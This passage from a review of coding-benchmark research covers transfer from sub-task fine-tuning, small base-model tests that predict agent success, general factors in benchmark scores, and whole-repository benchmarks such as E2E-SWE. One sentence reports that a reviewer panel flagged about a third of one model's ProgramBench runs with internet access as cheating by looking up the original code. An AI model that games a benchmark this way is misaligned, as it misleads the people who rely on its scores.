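The prompt included the full text of the files to change, along with some relevant files that needed no changes. The model answered once and no code ran, so this too was training on an isolated sub-task.

The score on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with more tests, rose from 76.2% to 79.9%, or six more problems out of 164. The score on BigCodeBench-Hard, which has more difficult functions, didn't change. Wei and colleagues also trained a version with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked answers. Its training data started from the same issues but added general coding and conversation data. That version fell to 73.2% on HumanEval+ and lost three to five points on BigCodeBench-Hard.

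The gain on functions is modest, and much of the gain on issues could come from better formatting. In a test that supplied the right files, Llama 3.3 wrote only 12.2% of its answers in the required format and solved 5.4% of the issues. After reinforcement learning, it formatted 95.6% correctly and solved 34.8%. The share of correctly formatted answers that solved the issue therefore fell from 44% to 36%. This doesn't mean the model got worse, because the few answers it formatted correctly before training may have been for easier issues. The supervised version formatted its answers just as reliably, but only 31% of its correctly formatted answers solved the issue, which suggests that reinforcement learning did teach something beyond the format.

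### What could explain the different results

The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning largely teaches a model how to work in a particular setting. Hybrid-Gym kept the harness, tools and output format the same between training and testing, and its gains carried over. The main Django tests changed all three, and the gains mostly disappeared. When Shibaev and colleagues restored the harness, they found a large difference on a task the model hadn't trained on.

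If so, skills learned on sub-tasks might be present but unusable until a model learns the new setting. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Kimi-Dev*. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model to find the right files, edit them and write tests, each in a single answer, and then fine-tuned it on varying numbers of agent trajectories. With 100 trajectories, it did as well on SWE-bench Verified as the original base model with all 5,016. Some of this head start may come from the early training data, which included examples of agents at work. A version with only that early training reached the same level with 200 trajectories, so the later practice on sub-tasks made less difference than the comparison with the base model suggests.

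The training method may matter as well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared models that had improved equally on a new task and found that those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. They could predict the loss from how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

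KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to an answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already gives, so it tends to change the model less than imitating someone else's answers does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to training on the model's own answers.

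This fits SWE-RL, where the supervised version got worse on function-level tasks. It also fits DeepSWE-Preview, the only one of the seven models in the Django study that improved on most of the other tasks. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning alone, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). But DeepSWE-Preview also started from a different model than the other six, and Shenfeld and colleagues ran their language-model experiments on a model with only 3 billion parameters. The training method also cannot explain everything, since Hybrid-Gym used supervised fine-tuning on other models' trajectories.

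Variety in the training data probably helps too. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 493 trajectories of issue fixing and general project work, and it solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding 211 trajectories of writing tests and building libraries raised this to 17.0%, although none of them involved fixing an issue. By contrast, each Django model was trained on one task in one project.

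Most of this evidence comes from open models of 2024 and 2025 that started out poor at agent work. Mehta and colleagues, of the training-data company Surge AI, tested a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code. After reinforcement learning on 1,700 agent tasks, it improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of issues, and it solved 5 of the 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon, up from 1. SWE-Marathon requires building complete systems, and its harness was not used in training.

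In failed runs on one benchmark, the original Kimi model had typically passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On the newly solved tasks that the researchers read, the trained model checked every stated requirement and protected code that already worked. They conclude that it had learned "a way of finishing work." That is a broader habit than knowing one harness's commands, but all six benchmarks test agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also got better at writing a single function.

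The obvious missing experiment is to train some copies of one model on sub-tasks and others on whole issues, then test every copy on both kinds of task, with and without a harness.

### Evidence from training and evidence from measurement

Failed transfer doesn't show that benchmark scores are unrelated. Suppose a model's scores on two tasks are

A = g + a and B = g + b

where g stands for whatever helps with both, such as a larger model or better general training, and a and b stand for what helps with only one. If models differ mainly in g, those with a high A will usually have a high B. Fine-tuning that raises only a will raise A and leave B where it was. The correlation among the other models is as real as before, but it no longer says much about this one.

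In the Django study, models that did better on one task tended to do better on the others, but training on any one task mostly failed to improve performance on the others. Shibaev and colleagues trained three Qwen models and also ran eight commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to check that the tasks were solvable. Across these eight and the three Qwen models before training, the rank correlation works out at 0.74 between generation and completion, 0.71 between generation and repair, and 0.61 between completion and repair.

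The correlations depend heavily on the gap between strong and weak models. Among the eight commercial models, they are 0.55, 0.26 and 0.17. Gemini 3 Pro came first on completion and last on repair. Shibaev and colleagues likewise accept that benchmarks distinguish models of very different ability, but doubt that they can distinguish models of similar ability.

The ranking of two models can also reverse from one task to another. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 23.0% to 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified but lost by 43.5% to 60.2% on code completion. On generation and repair, the two were within about three points of each other. One such reversal is compatible with a fairly strong correlation across many models, though it would matter to someone choosing a model for code completion.

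Fine-tuning can make a model's score on one benchmark a much less reliable measure of its general coding ability. SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 17 points above Qwen3-32B, but it scored 25.2% on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3-32B scored 61.0%.

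## Predicting a coding agent's success from small tests

Companies that build coding agents have to choose a base model before they pay for the expensive fine-tuning that turns it into a finished product. A base model has learned from large amounts of text and code but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or work as an agent, so companies have to predict how capable it will become. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, looked for small tests that could guide this choice. They tested ten base models and compared the results with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the finished versions.

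### Six existing tests

The researchers first tried benchmarks that a base model can complete without working as an agent. The last column gives the rank correlation between the base models' scores on these benchmarks and the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | What the model does | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writes a short function from its description | −0.394 |
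| MBPP | Writes a short function from a brief request | 0.091 |
| CRUXEval-I | Finds an input that makes a function return a given output | 0.394 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves programming-contest puzzles | 0.455 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicts what a function will return | 0.758 |
| RepoBench XFirst | Writes the next line of a file, which uses code from another file | 0.830 |

With only ten models, chance could plausibly explain any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65. The first four tests may therefore have no relationship with the finished scores, even though HumanEval's result, taken at face value, means that base models with higher scores tended to become worse agents.

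The other two, RepoBench and CRUXEval-O, did predict the finished scores, although they are also isolated sub-tasks. RepoBench is the only one of the six that includes code from elsewhere in a project. CRUXEval-O includes no project code, but it requires the model to work out what code does when it runs. Yu and colleagues think fixing a bug resembles this more than it resembles writing a new function.

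### Bunched scores

The researchers think that bunched scores, also called range compression, help explain the weak results. The ten base models scored between 67.2% and 86.0% on MBPP, while their finished versions scored between 38.8% and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. When scores are close together, small random errors can change the order. If S is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and N is that of the random error, then roughly

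observed correlation = true correlation × √(S² / (S² + N²))

If a model solves 80% of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error of its score is about 3 points. If the true scores of the models being compared also have a standard deviation of 3 points, the observed correlation between HumanEval scores and success on repository tasks would average about 0.71, even if HumanEval measured exactly the right ability. With a standard deviation of 12 points, it would average about 0.97.

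Closely bunched scores can't be the whole explanation. RepoBench scores were even closer together than MBPP scores, between 73.2% and 82.8%, yet RepoBench predicted agent success best. A test with little random error can rank models by small differences. Some developers may also have trained their base models on more short exercises than other developers did, which would raise HumanEval and MBPP scores without producing a better agent.

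Finished models' scores also bunch together. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected scores from the technical reports of 117 recent models. The middle 80% of HumanEval scores covered only 12 points, compared with 34 for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Only four of the models had a HumanEval score. The top scores on SWE-bench Verified are now close together too. On Vals AI's SWE-bench leaderboard of September 1, 2026, the first three models scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, a difference of four tasks out of 500 between first and third.

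### Cutting tests out of successful runs

Yu and colleagues then built their own small tests from recorded successful runs by stronger agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3) on three end-to-end benchmarks. One benchmark was DeepSWE, a set of new, long engineering tasks in several languages (unrelated to the DeepSWE-Preview model in the Django study).

A program replayed each run in a fresh copy of the project and ran the task's hidden tests on the code as it stood after different edits. The first step at which all the tests passed was the decisive step:

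T\* = the smallest T for which the code after step T passes

To save time, the program checked only some of the edits. It started with one in the middle of the run, then searched the earlier half if the tests passed or the later half if they failed. This assumes that code keeps passing once it has started to pass.

Suppose an agent fixed the Django username bug by changing one class and then the other. The hidden tests check both classes, so they would fail after the first change and pass after the second, which would be the decisive step. A small test built from this run would show the base model everything before that step, including the bug report, the files the agent had read, the commands it had run and the first change. The base model would then only have to handle the second change.

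The researchers used the decisive step in three ways. The first test measures how probable the base model finds the successful agent's action, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model gives to each token t of the action, given everything before it, and B is the length of the action in bytes. If a model gives a 40-byte edit a total probability of 1 in 16, the edit scores 4 bits, or 0.1 bits per byte. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even when they split text into different tokens. The score leaves out the punctuation and labels of the tool call, because a base model may never have seen that format.

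The second test is multiple choice. The model sees the successful action and three alternatives that other models proposed at the same point and that failed the hidden tests. It can reason briefly before it answers. Each question appears four times, with the options in a different order each time, so that a preference for, say, option A cancels out.

In the third test, the base model takes over from the recorded agent at the decisive step and has up to three steps to finish the task. It gets 32 attempts, and the task counts as solved if any attempt passes the hidden tests. Base models often continued the transcript as prose instead of acting, so the researchers wrote the opening characters of the tool call for them. On a small sample, this raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50%.

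### How well the new tests predicted

When the researchers built the tests from DeepSWE runs, the rank correlations with finished SWE-bench Verified scores were 0.964 for bits per byte, 0.867 for multiple choice and 0.951 for taking over the run. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n³ − n)

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For ten models, 0.964 is what three swaps between neighbors would produce.

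The table gives scores for the second and third tests, along with the results from running six of the base models end to end on SWE-bench Verified.

| Base model | Multiple choice (%) | Solved after taking over (%) | End to end (%) | Finished version, end to end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.3 | 45.8 | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.2 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Hy3-Preview | 50.8 | 26.7 | not run | 78.0 |
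| Kimi-K2 | 40.5 | 21.7 | not run | 71.3 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 46.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 38.8 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-Super | 41.2 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 35.6 | 10.8 | not run | 57.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 34.8 | 10.8 | not run | 52.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 28.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 38.8 |

The end-to-end benchmark was misleading here. Qwen-3.5-35B was the only one of the six base models to solve any tasks, so it ranked first, but its finished version ranked fourth of the six. The researchers suspect that its early training included more agent transcripts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored zero because it couldn't operate the harness, yet it solved 45.8% of the DeepSWE tasks in the third test, where another agent had done the earlier steps and the researchers had started the tool call.

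A small test can therefore predict an agent's success well if it keeps the context of the real task. HumanEval removes that context, and in the end-to-end run, the models' trouble with tools obscured their coding ability. The choice of step mattered less, since measuring bits per byte over all the steps of a run still gave a correlation of 0.915, compared with 0.964 for the decisive step alone.

The tests also predicted results on other end-to-end benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, the correlations were between 0.927 and 0.976. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, they were 0.833 for bits per byte, 0.796 for multiple choice and 0.930 for taking over the run. RepoBench's correlation fell to 0.505 there.

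### Prediction without understanding

The best predictor, bits per byte, barely distinguishes a working edit from a broken one. The researchers used it to answer the multiple-choice questions by picking the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. On the DeepSWE questions, the ten models averaged 26.9%, when guessing would give 25%. So a base model that assigns a high probability to the right edit usually assigns about the same probability to wrong ones. The measure can still rank models, perhaps because stronger ones are better at predicting any sensible continuation of a programmer's work.

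Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) built *APTBench* by turning successful agent runs into short questions for base models, such as which plan to follow next or which lines contain the bug. They found that general tests were poor predictors of how well finished agents performed. Six models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. APTBench scores tracked the agents' results much more closely.

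Yu and colleagues ran APTBench on their own ten models and got a rank correlation of 0.879 for its software questions. Its web-research questions had a slightly higher correlation, 0.903, although they involve no programming. One measure, which compared the models' answers to Chinese research questions with reference answers, reached 0.988, but it was the highest of 19 measures, so luck probably helped. The web-research average is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a test must contain code to predict coding ability.

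Some questions with real code predicted agents' success poorly, with correlations of 0.377 for finding the faulty lines and 0.316 for choosing a suitable test. In the original experiments by Qin and colleagues, all 14 models scored between 22% and 34% on finding the faulty lines, so scores can also cluster at the low end. The researchers found that APTBench predicted better without the questions with the longest contexts, probably because some base models handled long inputs badly.

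APTBench also predicted well despite many bad questions. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of its software questions and judged 43.2% invalid. In one, two options had identical wording but only one counted as correct. A test with a faulty answer key can still rank models correctly if the stronger ones choose the expected answers more often.

### How much ten models can show

Yu and colleagues report no confidence intervals for their correlations. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.85 to 0.99 for the bits-per-byte result and 0.40 to 0.96 for RepoBench. The new test is probably a good predictor, but ten models are too few to show how much better it is than RepoBench.

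The ten models also differ widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank. Among the five strongest finished models, which scored within ten points of one another, the rank correlation is 0.82 for taking over the run but only 0.30 for multiple choice. Five models are too few to establish either figure, but a company choosing between two strong candidates should expect less help from these tests than the headline numbers suggest. The study also doesn't check how well a simple measure like model size would have predicted the results.

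The results depend somewhat on design choices. When the researchers built the third test from SWE-bench Verified runs, its correlation was 0.988 with 8 or 16 attempts per task but 0.906 with 32, because the best models' scores had begun to cluster near the top. An appendix gives a correlation of only 0.61 between scores on multiple-choice questions from SWE-Bench Pro and scores on SWE-bench Verified. That figure may be mislabeled, since the corresponding figures for the other two sources match the paper's correlations with Terminal-Bench.

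Another problem is that different companies finished training the ten models, using different data and methods, so a base model might have turned out well because of its potential or because of what its developer did next. The published scores may also come from different harnesses. *Position* (2026) cites Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6 that range from 62.9% to 74.7% depending on the harness.

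To separate the two, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical further training and ran them in the same harness. Nemotron-Nano reached 28.5% on SWE-bench Verified, Nemotron-Super 53.1% and Qwen-3.5-35B 61.2%, the same order as in the published scores. All three tests predicted this order when built from SWE-Bench Pro runs. When built from DeepSWE runs, bits per byte and multiple choice each ranked one pair of models in the wrong order. Three models can finish in only six orders, so these results are reassuring but limited evidence.

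The study is also about base models, so HumanEval's poor result doesn't show that a finished model's HumanEval score is useless for predicting its performance as an agent.

### A general factor in finished models' scores

The strongest argument that isolated tests are informative about finished models is that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at nearly all of them. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and called the common element a general factor.

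Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model, combined with two per benchmark, describe most of the table:

score (relative to the benchmark's average) ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Here u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. The first factor, u₁ and v₁, acts as general ability, since a higher u₁ goes with higher scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second, u₂ and v₂, separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search. When the researchers hid half of a model's scores and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 4.6 points.

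Scores on SWE-bench Verified correlate strongly with scores on AIME and MATH-500, two sets of mathematics problems that don't involve a codebase. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found five benchmarks that could predict the rest of a model's scores with a typical error of 3.9 points. These cover science questions, expert-level questions in many subjects, general knowledge, visual puzzles and programming contests. Performance on such questions is evidently quite informative about performance on end-to-end tasks. The 3.9-point figure is somewhat optimistic, because they picked the five benchmarks using the same table of scores on which they measured the error, and counted the known scores as perfect predictions.

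Several other analyses point the same way:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.
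- Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found an ordinary correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, across 34 models.

*One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (ghzhang233, 2026) reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.52 usually corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.7, so the result is close to Epoch AI's even though the number looks lower. At this level of correlation, two benchmarks disagree about the order of roughly one pair of models in four.

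The evidence is more mixed on how isolated coding tests relate to one another. *CoCo-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.84 between scores on writing code and on two tests of understanding it. In *DevBench* (2026), correlations between kinds of code completion ranged from 0.16 to 0.74, so one small test can't replace all the others. *BenchScope* (2026) analyzed individual tasks within benchmarks and found that the largest common factor explained 50.5% of the variation in results on SWE-bench Verified but only 16.5% on BigCodeBench, whose isolated functions apparently require more varied skills.

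### Similar models are harder to rank

As in the Django study, these correlations depend on which models the researchers include. Take the two scores A = g + a and B = g + b again, with g as general ability. If g, a and b are unrelated, and a and b each have a standard deviation of s, then

correlation = Var(g) / (Var(g) + s²)

If s is 10 points and the standard deviation of the models' general ability is 30 points, the correlation is 0.90. With the same tests, the correlation is 0.20 if that standard deviation is only 5 points, as it might be among leading models released within a few months of each other.

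Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table includes models ranging from Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-5.5. Almost any test would rank those two correctly. Epoch AI similarly warns that benchmarks show higher correlations when they cover models with a wide range of release dates, because newer models are better at nearly everything.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks, including HumanEval, among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024. The later group has just four models, so the drop could be due to chance. Krakauer suggests that models trained to reason at length have begun to specialize, but scores bunching together on old benchmarks would have a similar effect.

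Scores may not be useful for ranking the strongest models. The five best coding models in Amin's data were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, although their science scores differed by up to 9.1 points. Even models far apart on one test can rank in the opposite order on another, as Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did in the tests by Shibaev and colleagues.

A general factor does not explain why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities that would produce much the same table of scores. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves performance on most tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

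The analysis found a weak second factor on which Claude models scored high because they were strong at agent work but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding. The failed transfer in the Django study also fits that reading. If that reading is right, an isolated test will continue to predict agent performance only while developers keep improving both the tested skill and agent work.

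## Building a whole repository from a specification

On SWE-bench, an agent starts from a project that other people have already designed, but some researchers instead give the agent only a description of a project and have it write all the code. Until 2026, agents almost never completed such projects. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) then reported in *E2E-SWE* that the best of 13 models completed 67.7% of the projects in a new benchmark. They suspect that older scores were so low partly because many of the older descriptions didn't contain enough information to build the project correctly.

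### Earlier whole-repository benchmarks

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *Commit0* from 54 Python libraries. They removed the body of every function meant for users, keeping its name, inputs and docstring, and deleted the internal helper functions. The agent received this skeleton and the library's documentation, and had to write code that passed the library's tests, which it could run any number of times. The paper describes this as building a library from scratch, but the skeleton already provided the division into files and the main functions.

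No agent reproduced a whole library. On the 16 easier libraries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 17.8% of the tests with its first draft and 29.3% after revising its code in response to test failures. Revision sometimes reduced the number of passing tests. On cookiecutter, which creates new projects from templates, the number fell from 108 to 16 out of 367, while on tinydb, a small database, it rose from 27 to 64 out of 201. Xie and colleagues later used the same 16 libraries to test Hybrid-Gym.

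*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gives the agent an empty folder and one document, averaging about 18,800 tokens, that describes a Python project and the functions it must provide. The benchmark then runs the project's original tests on the result. Across 104 projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code passed the highest average share of the tests, 40.2%, but completed only three projects. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the most, five. GPT-5 completed one, apparently because it kept stopping to wait for a user's reply. In 84.5% of its runs it never declared the job finished, so its score is weak evidence of how well it can program.

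*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working program instead of a full description. The agent can run the program and read its documentation but can't see the code. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a widely used database. None of the nine models fully reproduced any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a similar benchmark, built by Epoch AI, on which models did rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code.

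### Solvability

Ding and colleagues argue that a low score shows a model's weakness only if the tasks are solvable. They consider a task solvable if an agent can work out every tested behavior from the specification and any program that meets the specification can pass, regardless of its internal structure.

An agent can follow a specification and still fail a hidden test. For example, the specification for a date library might require it to reject impossible dates without saying which type of error to raise, while the test accepts only one type. The models that had to write SubdomainMiddleware without seeing `get_domain` were in a similar position. Researchers have found many such faults in SWE-bench tasks, each of which covers a single issue. A whole project has far more requirements, and one mismatch makes full success impossible. E2E-SWE has a median of 38 hidden tests per task. If each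 test had a 1% chance of depending on something the specification leaves open, about 32% of tasks with 38 tests would be unsolvable.

The risk is greater when researchers reuse a project's own tests, as in *NL2Repo-Bench*. Developers write those tests to maintain one codebase, so the tests may call internal helpers that another correct version wouldn't have. To try to prevent this, *NL2Repo-Bench* checked that each document covered every function in the original project, and a senior engineer examined the failures of strong agents and corrected faulty documents. It is unclear how many faults remained.

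Missing information is a less likely explanation for the zeros on ProgramBench, because an agent can run the original program to see what it does with a given input. Yang and colleagues also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. The agent still has to think of the right inputs to try, so a low score may reflect poor investigation of the program as well as poor coding.

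### How Meta wrote and repaired the tasks

E2E-SWE has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, 103 of them in Python. Each task is based on a real GitHub project, and the median project has 7,360 lines of code. A software engineer and a language model first wrote new tests for each project. These tests check only what a user of the software could observe. The engineer and the model used the project's original tests only to find intended behaviors and unusual cases.

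They wrote the specification after the tests, to fit them. Every tested behavior had to appear in the specification or follow from a standard convention in the field, and the tests had to cover every behavior the specification described. When a test depended on a choice the specification left open, they either added the choice to the specification or loosened the test.

Language models then reviewed each task over several rounds. One reviewer compared the tests with the original project, without reading the specification, to check that the tests covered the main functions. Another compared the specification with the tests without seeing the original project, which made it easier to notice when a test relied on knowledge an agent wouldn't have. Agents then attempted the task, and a reviewer decided whether each failure was due to the agent or to a flaw in the task. A separate agent fixed the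 flaws.

As a final check, Ding and colleagues audited 744 attempts, one at every task by each of four models. They attributed at least one test failure to the task rather than the model in 29 attempts (3.9%). Sixteen of these would have succeeded if the disputed tests were ignored, while the other 13 also contained real mistakes by the model.

The 3.9% is a share of all attempts, including successful ones. The four models failed about half the time, so roughly 8% of failed attempts involved a suspected task fault. The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the four models under audit. It used the same kind of review that had guided the repairs, so faults that this kind of review tends to miss would remain. The judge could also overcount faults by blaming the task when a requirement follows from several separate parts of the specification.

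### Results for 13 models

Each model made four attempts at every task, with up to four hours per attempt, using a simple harness with a command line and a file editor. The models had no internet access, which matters because the original projects are public. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access in ProgramBench, a panel of language models flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs as cheating, mostly for looking up the original code.

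The agent also had to write an installation script. The researchers copied its project into a clean environment, ran the script and then the hidden tests, so a project that worked only on the agent's machine would fail. The last column below comes from a second experiment, in which they ran each of the same models once on NL2Repo-Bench.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Tokens written per E2E-SWE attempt (thousands) | E2E-SWE, completed (%) | NL2Repo-Bench, completed (%) |
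|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | xhigh | 263 | 67.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | high | 175 | 65.3 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 93 | 61.2 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | xhigh | 209 | 51.9 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | max | 117 | 51.8 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 118 | 46.1 | 12.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | max | 157 | 45.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | xhigh | 231 | 43.1 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | high | 171 | 42.3 | 14.4 |
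| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 166 | 36.7 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 120 | 22.6 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | high | 191 | 22.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | high | 115 | 11.7 | 8.7 |

E2E-SWE separates some models that now score almost the same on SWE-bench Verified. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but they are 6.5 points apart on E2E-SWE. Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked seventh on E2E-SWE, so there is no sign that the company's benchmark favors it.

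Ding and colleagues varied reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks as it works, for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both models completed more projects with each step from low to xhigh. Moving Opus 4.8 from xhigh to max used many more tokens without further improvement. Small differences in the table may therefore come from the effort settings. Claude Fable 5 scored 2.4 points below Opus 5, a difference of four to five tasks, but it ran at a lower setting because its reasoning at xhigh often exceeded the limit on a single reply.

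Published E2E-SWE scores for newer models are hard to find. The paper's table doesn't include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, or *Muse Wonder* (2026), which Meta released 11 days after the paper.

### All-or-nothing grading

An E2E-SWE project counts as complete only if it passes every hidden test. If an agent has the same chance p of passing each of n tests, and the results are independent, it completes the project with probability pⁿ. The table below uses test counts of 21, 38 and 96, which are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in E2E-SWE, and 770, which is the median in ProgramBench.

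| Chance of passing each test | 21 tests | 38 tests | 96 tests | 770 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 91% | 46% |
| 99% | 81% | 68% | 38% | 0.04% |
| 95% | 34% | 14% | 0.7% | about 0% |

On a task with 38 tests, a model with a 99% chance of passing each test would pass all of them 68% of the time, and a model with a 95% chance would do so 14% of the time. These rates are close to the highest and lowest scores in E2E-SWE, so the best and worst models might differ by only about four points on a typical test. An agent that passes 99% of tests would almost never complete a ProgramBench task.

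One broken component can cause many tests to fail, so failures tend to cluster, and an agent should complete more projects than the formula predicts. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products and checked them with 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans. If failures were independent, about 52% of products would fully work at that pass rate, but the best actual result was 65%.

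Ding and colleagues refuse to give partial credit for two reasons. A project is a single piece of software, and one missing function can make it useless even if most tests pass. The share of tests passed also depends on how the test writers divided behavior into tests. If one writer checks a login page with a single test and another uses 20, the same broken page lowers the score by very different amounts.

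The objection to pass-or-fail scoring is that it hides how close the agent came. *From Repositories to Training Environments* gives NL2Repo-Bench scores of 75.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably the average share of tests passed, which is the benchmark's usual score. In the runs by Ding and colleagues, which used a different harness, the two models completed 22.1% and 7.7% of the projects. The two kinds of score can also rank models differently, as they did on SWE-Nexus. GPT-5.5's partial score was 45.1, lower than Sol's, but it completed 13 projects to Sol's 8. A developer who wants to know whether a project needs one small correction or a complete rewrite would learn more from the partial score.

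Under all-or-nothing grading, results still depend partly on how benchmark authors divide behavior into tests. An agent with an independent 99% chance of passing each test would complete 81% of projects with 21 tests but 38% of projects with 96. The lower rate reflects a larger job if the extra tests cover new behavior, but mainly stricter grading if they check the same behavior in more detail.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) combined the two methods for 100 tasks in existing projects. Each task gives weighted partial credit, but some requirements are compulsory because a maintainer would refuse to merge a change without them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. With this approach, a small flaw lowers the score less than a fatal one, but someone has to decide which flaws count as fatal.

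### Newer models or better tasks

The rise from five completed projects out of 104 in 2025 to 67.7% in 2026 reflects both newer models and different tasks. The second experiment by Ding and colleagues helps separate these effects by running newer models on NL2Repo-Bench, where the highest number of completed projects rose from 5 to 23. Some of that rise may come from the setup, because Ding and colleagues used a different harness and installed the required software in advance. Changing the benchmark made a bigger difference for Claude Opus 5, which scored 22.1% on NL2Repo-Bench and 67.7% on the other benchmark.

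These gains can't simply be split into a part due to the models and a part due to the tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 3 points higher on E2E-SWE than on NL2Repo-Bench, while Opus 5 scored 46 points higher and GPT-5.6 Sol 54. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed three times as many E2E-SWE tasks as Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the two completed the same number on NL2Repo-Bench. This would be expected if many NL2Repo-Bench tasks were unsolvable, since a stronger model can't do better on those. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is only 0.42 across the 13 models, partly because Sol came third on one and last on the other.

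Ding and colleagues note that the NL2Repo-Bench projects are smaller, with a median between 1,500 and 4,000 lines, and that models wrote less code for them. They conclude that greater complexity probably doesn't explain the lower scores. However, they didn't audit the failures on NL2Repo-Bench as they did those on their own benchmark, and longer test suites could also lower scores. The test suites of the 16 easier Commit0 libraries have a median of about 220 tests. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each test would pass all 220 only 11% of the time, even if every test were fair.

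The new tasks may also be easier for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Their specifications cover only the tested behavior, so an agent may have much less to build than the original developers did, and models generally wrote far less code than the original projects contain. The repairs also started from tests that agents had failed, so if a reviewer mistook an agent's real error for an unfair test, the repair made the task easier. Running the 13 models on the unrepaired tasks would show how much the repairs raised the scores.

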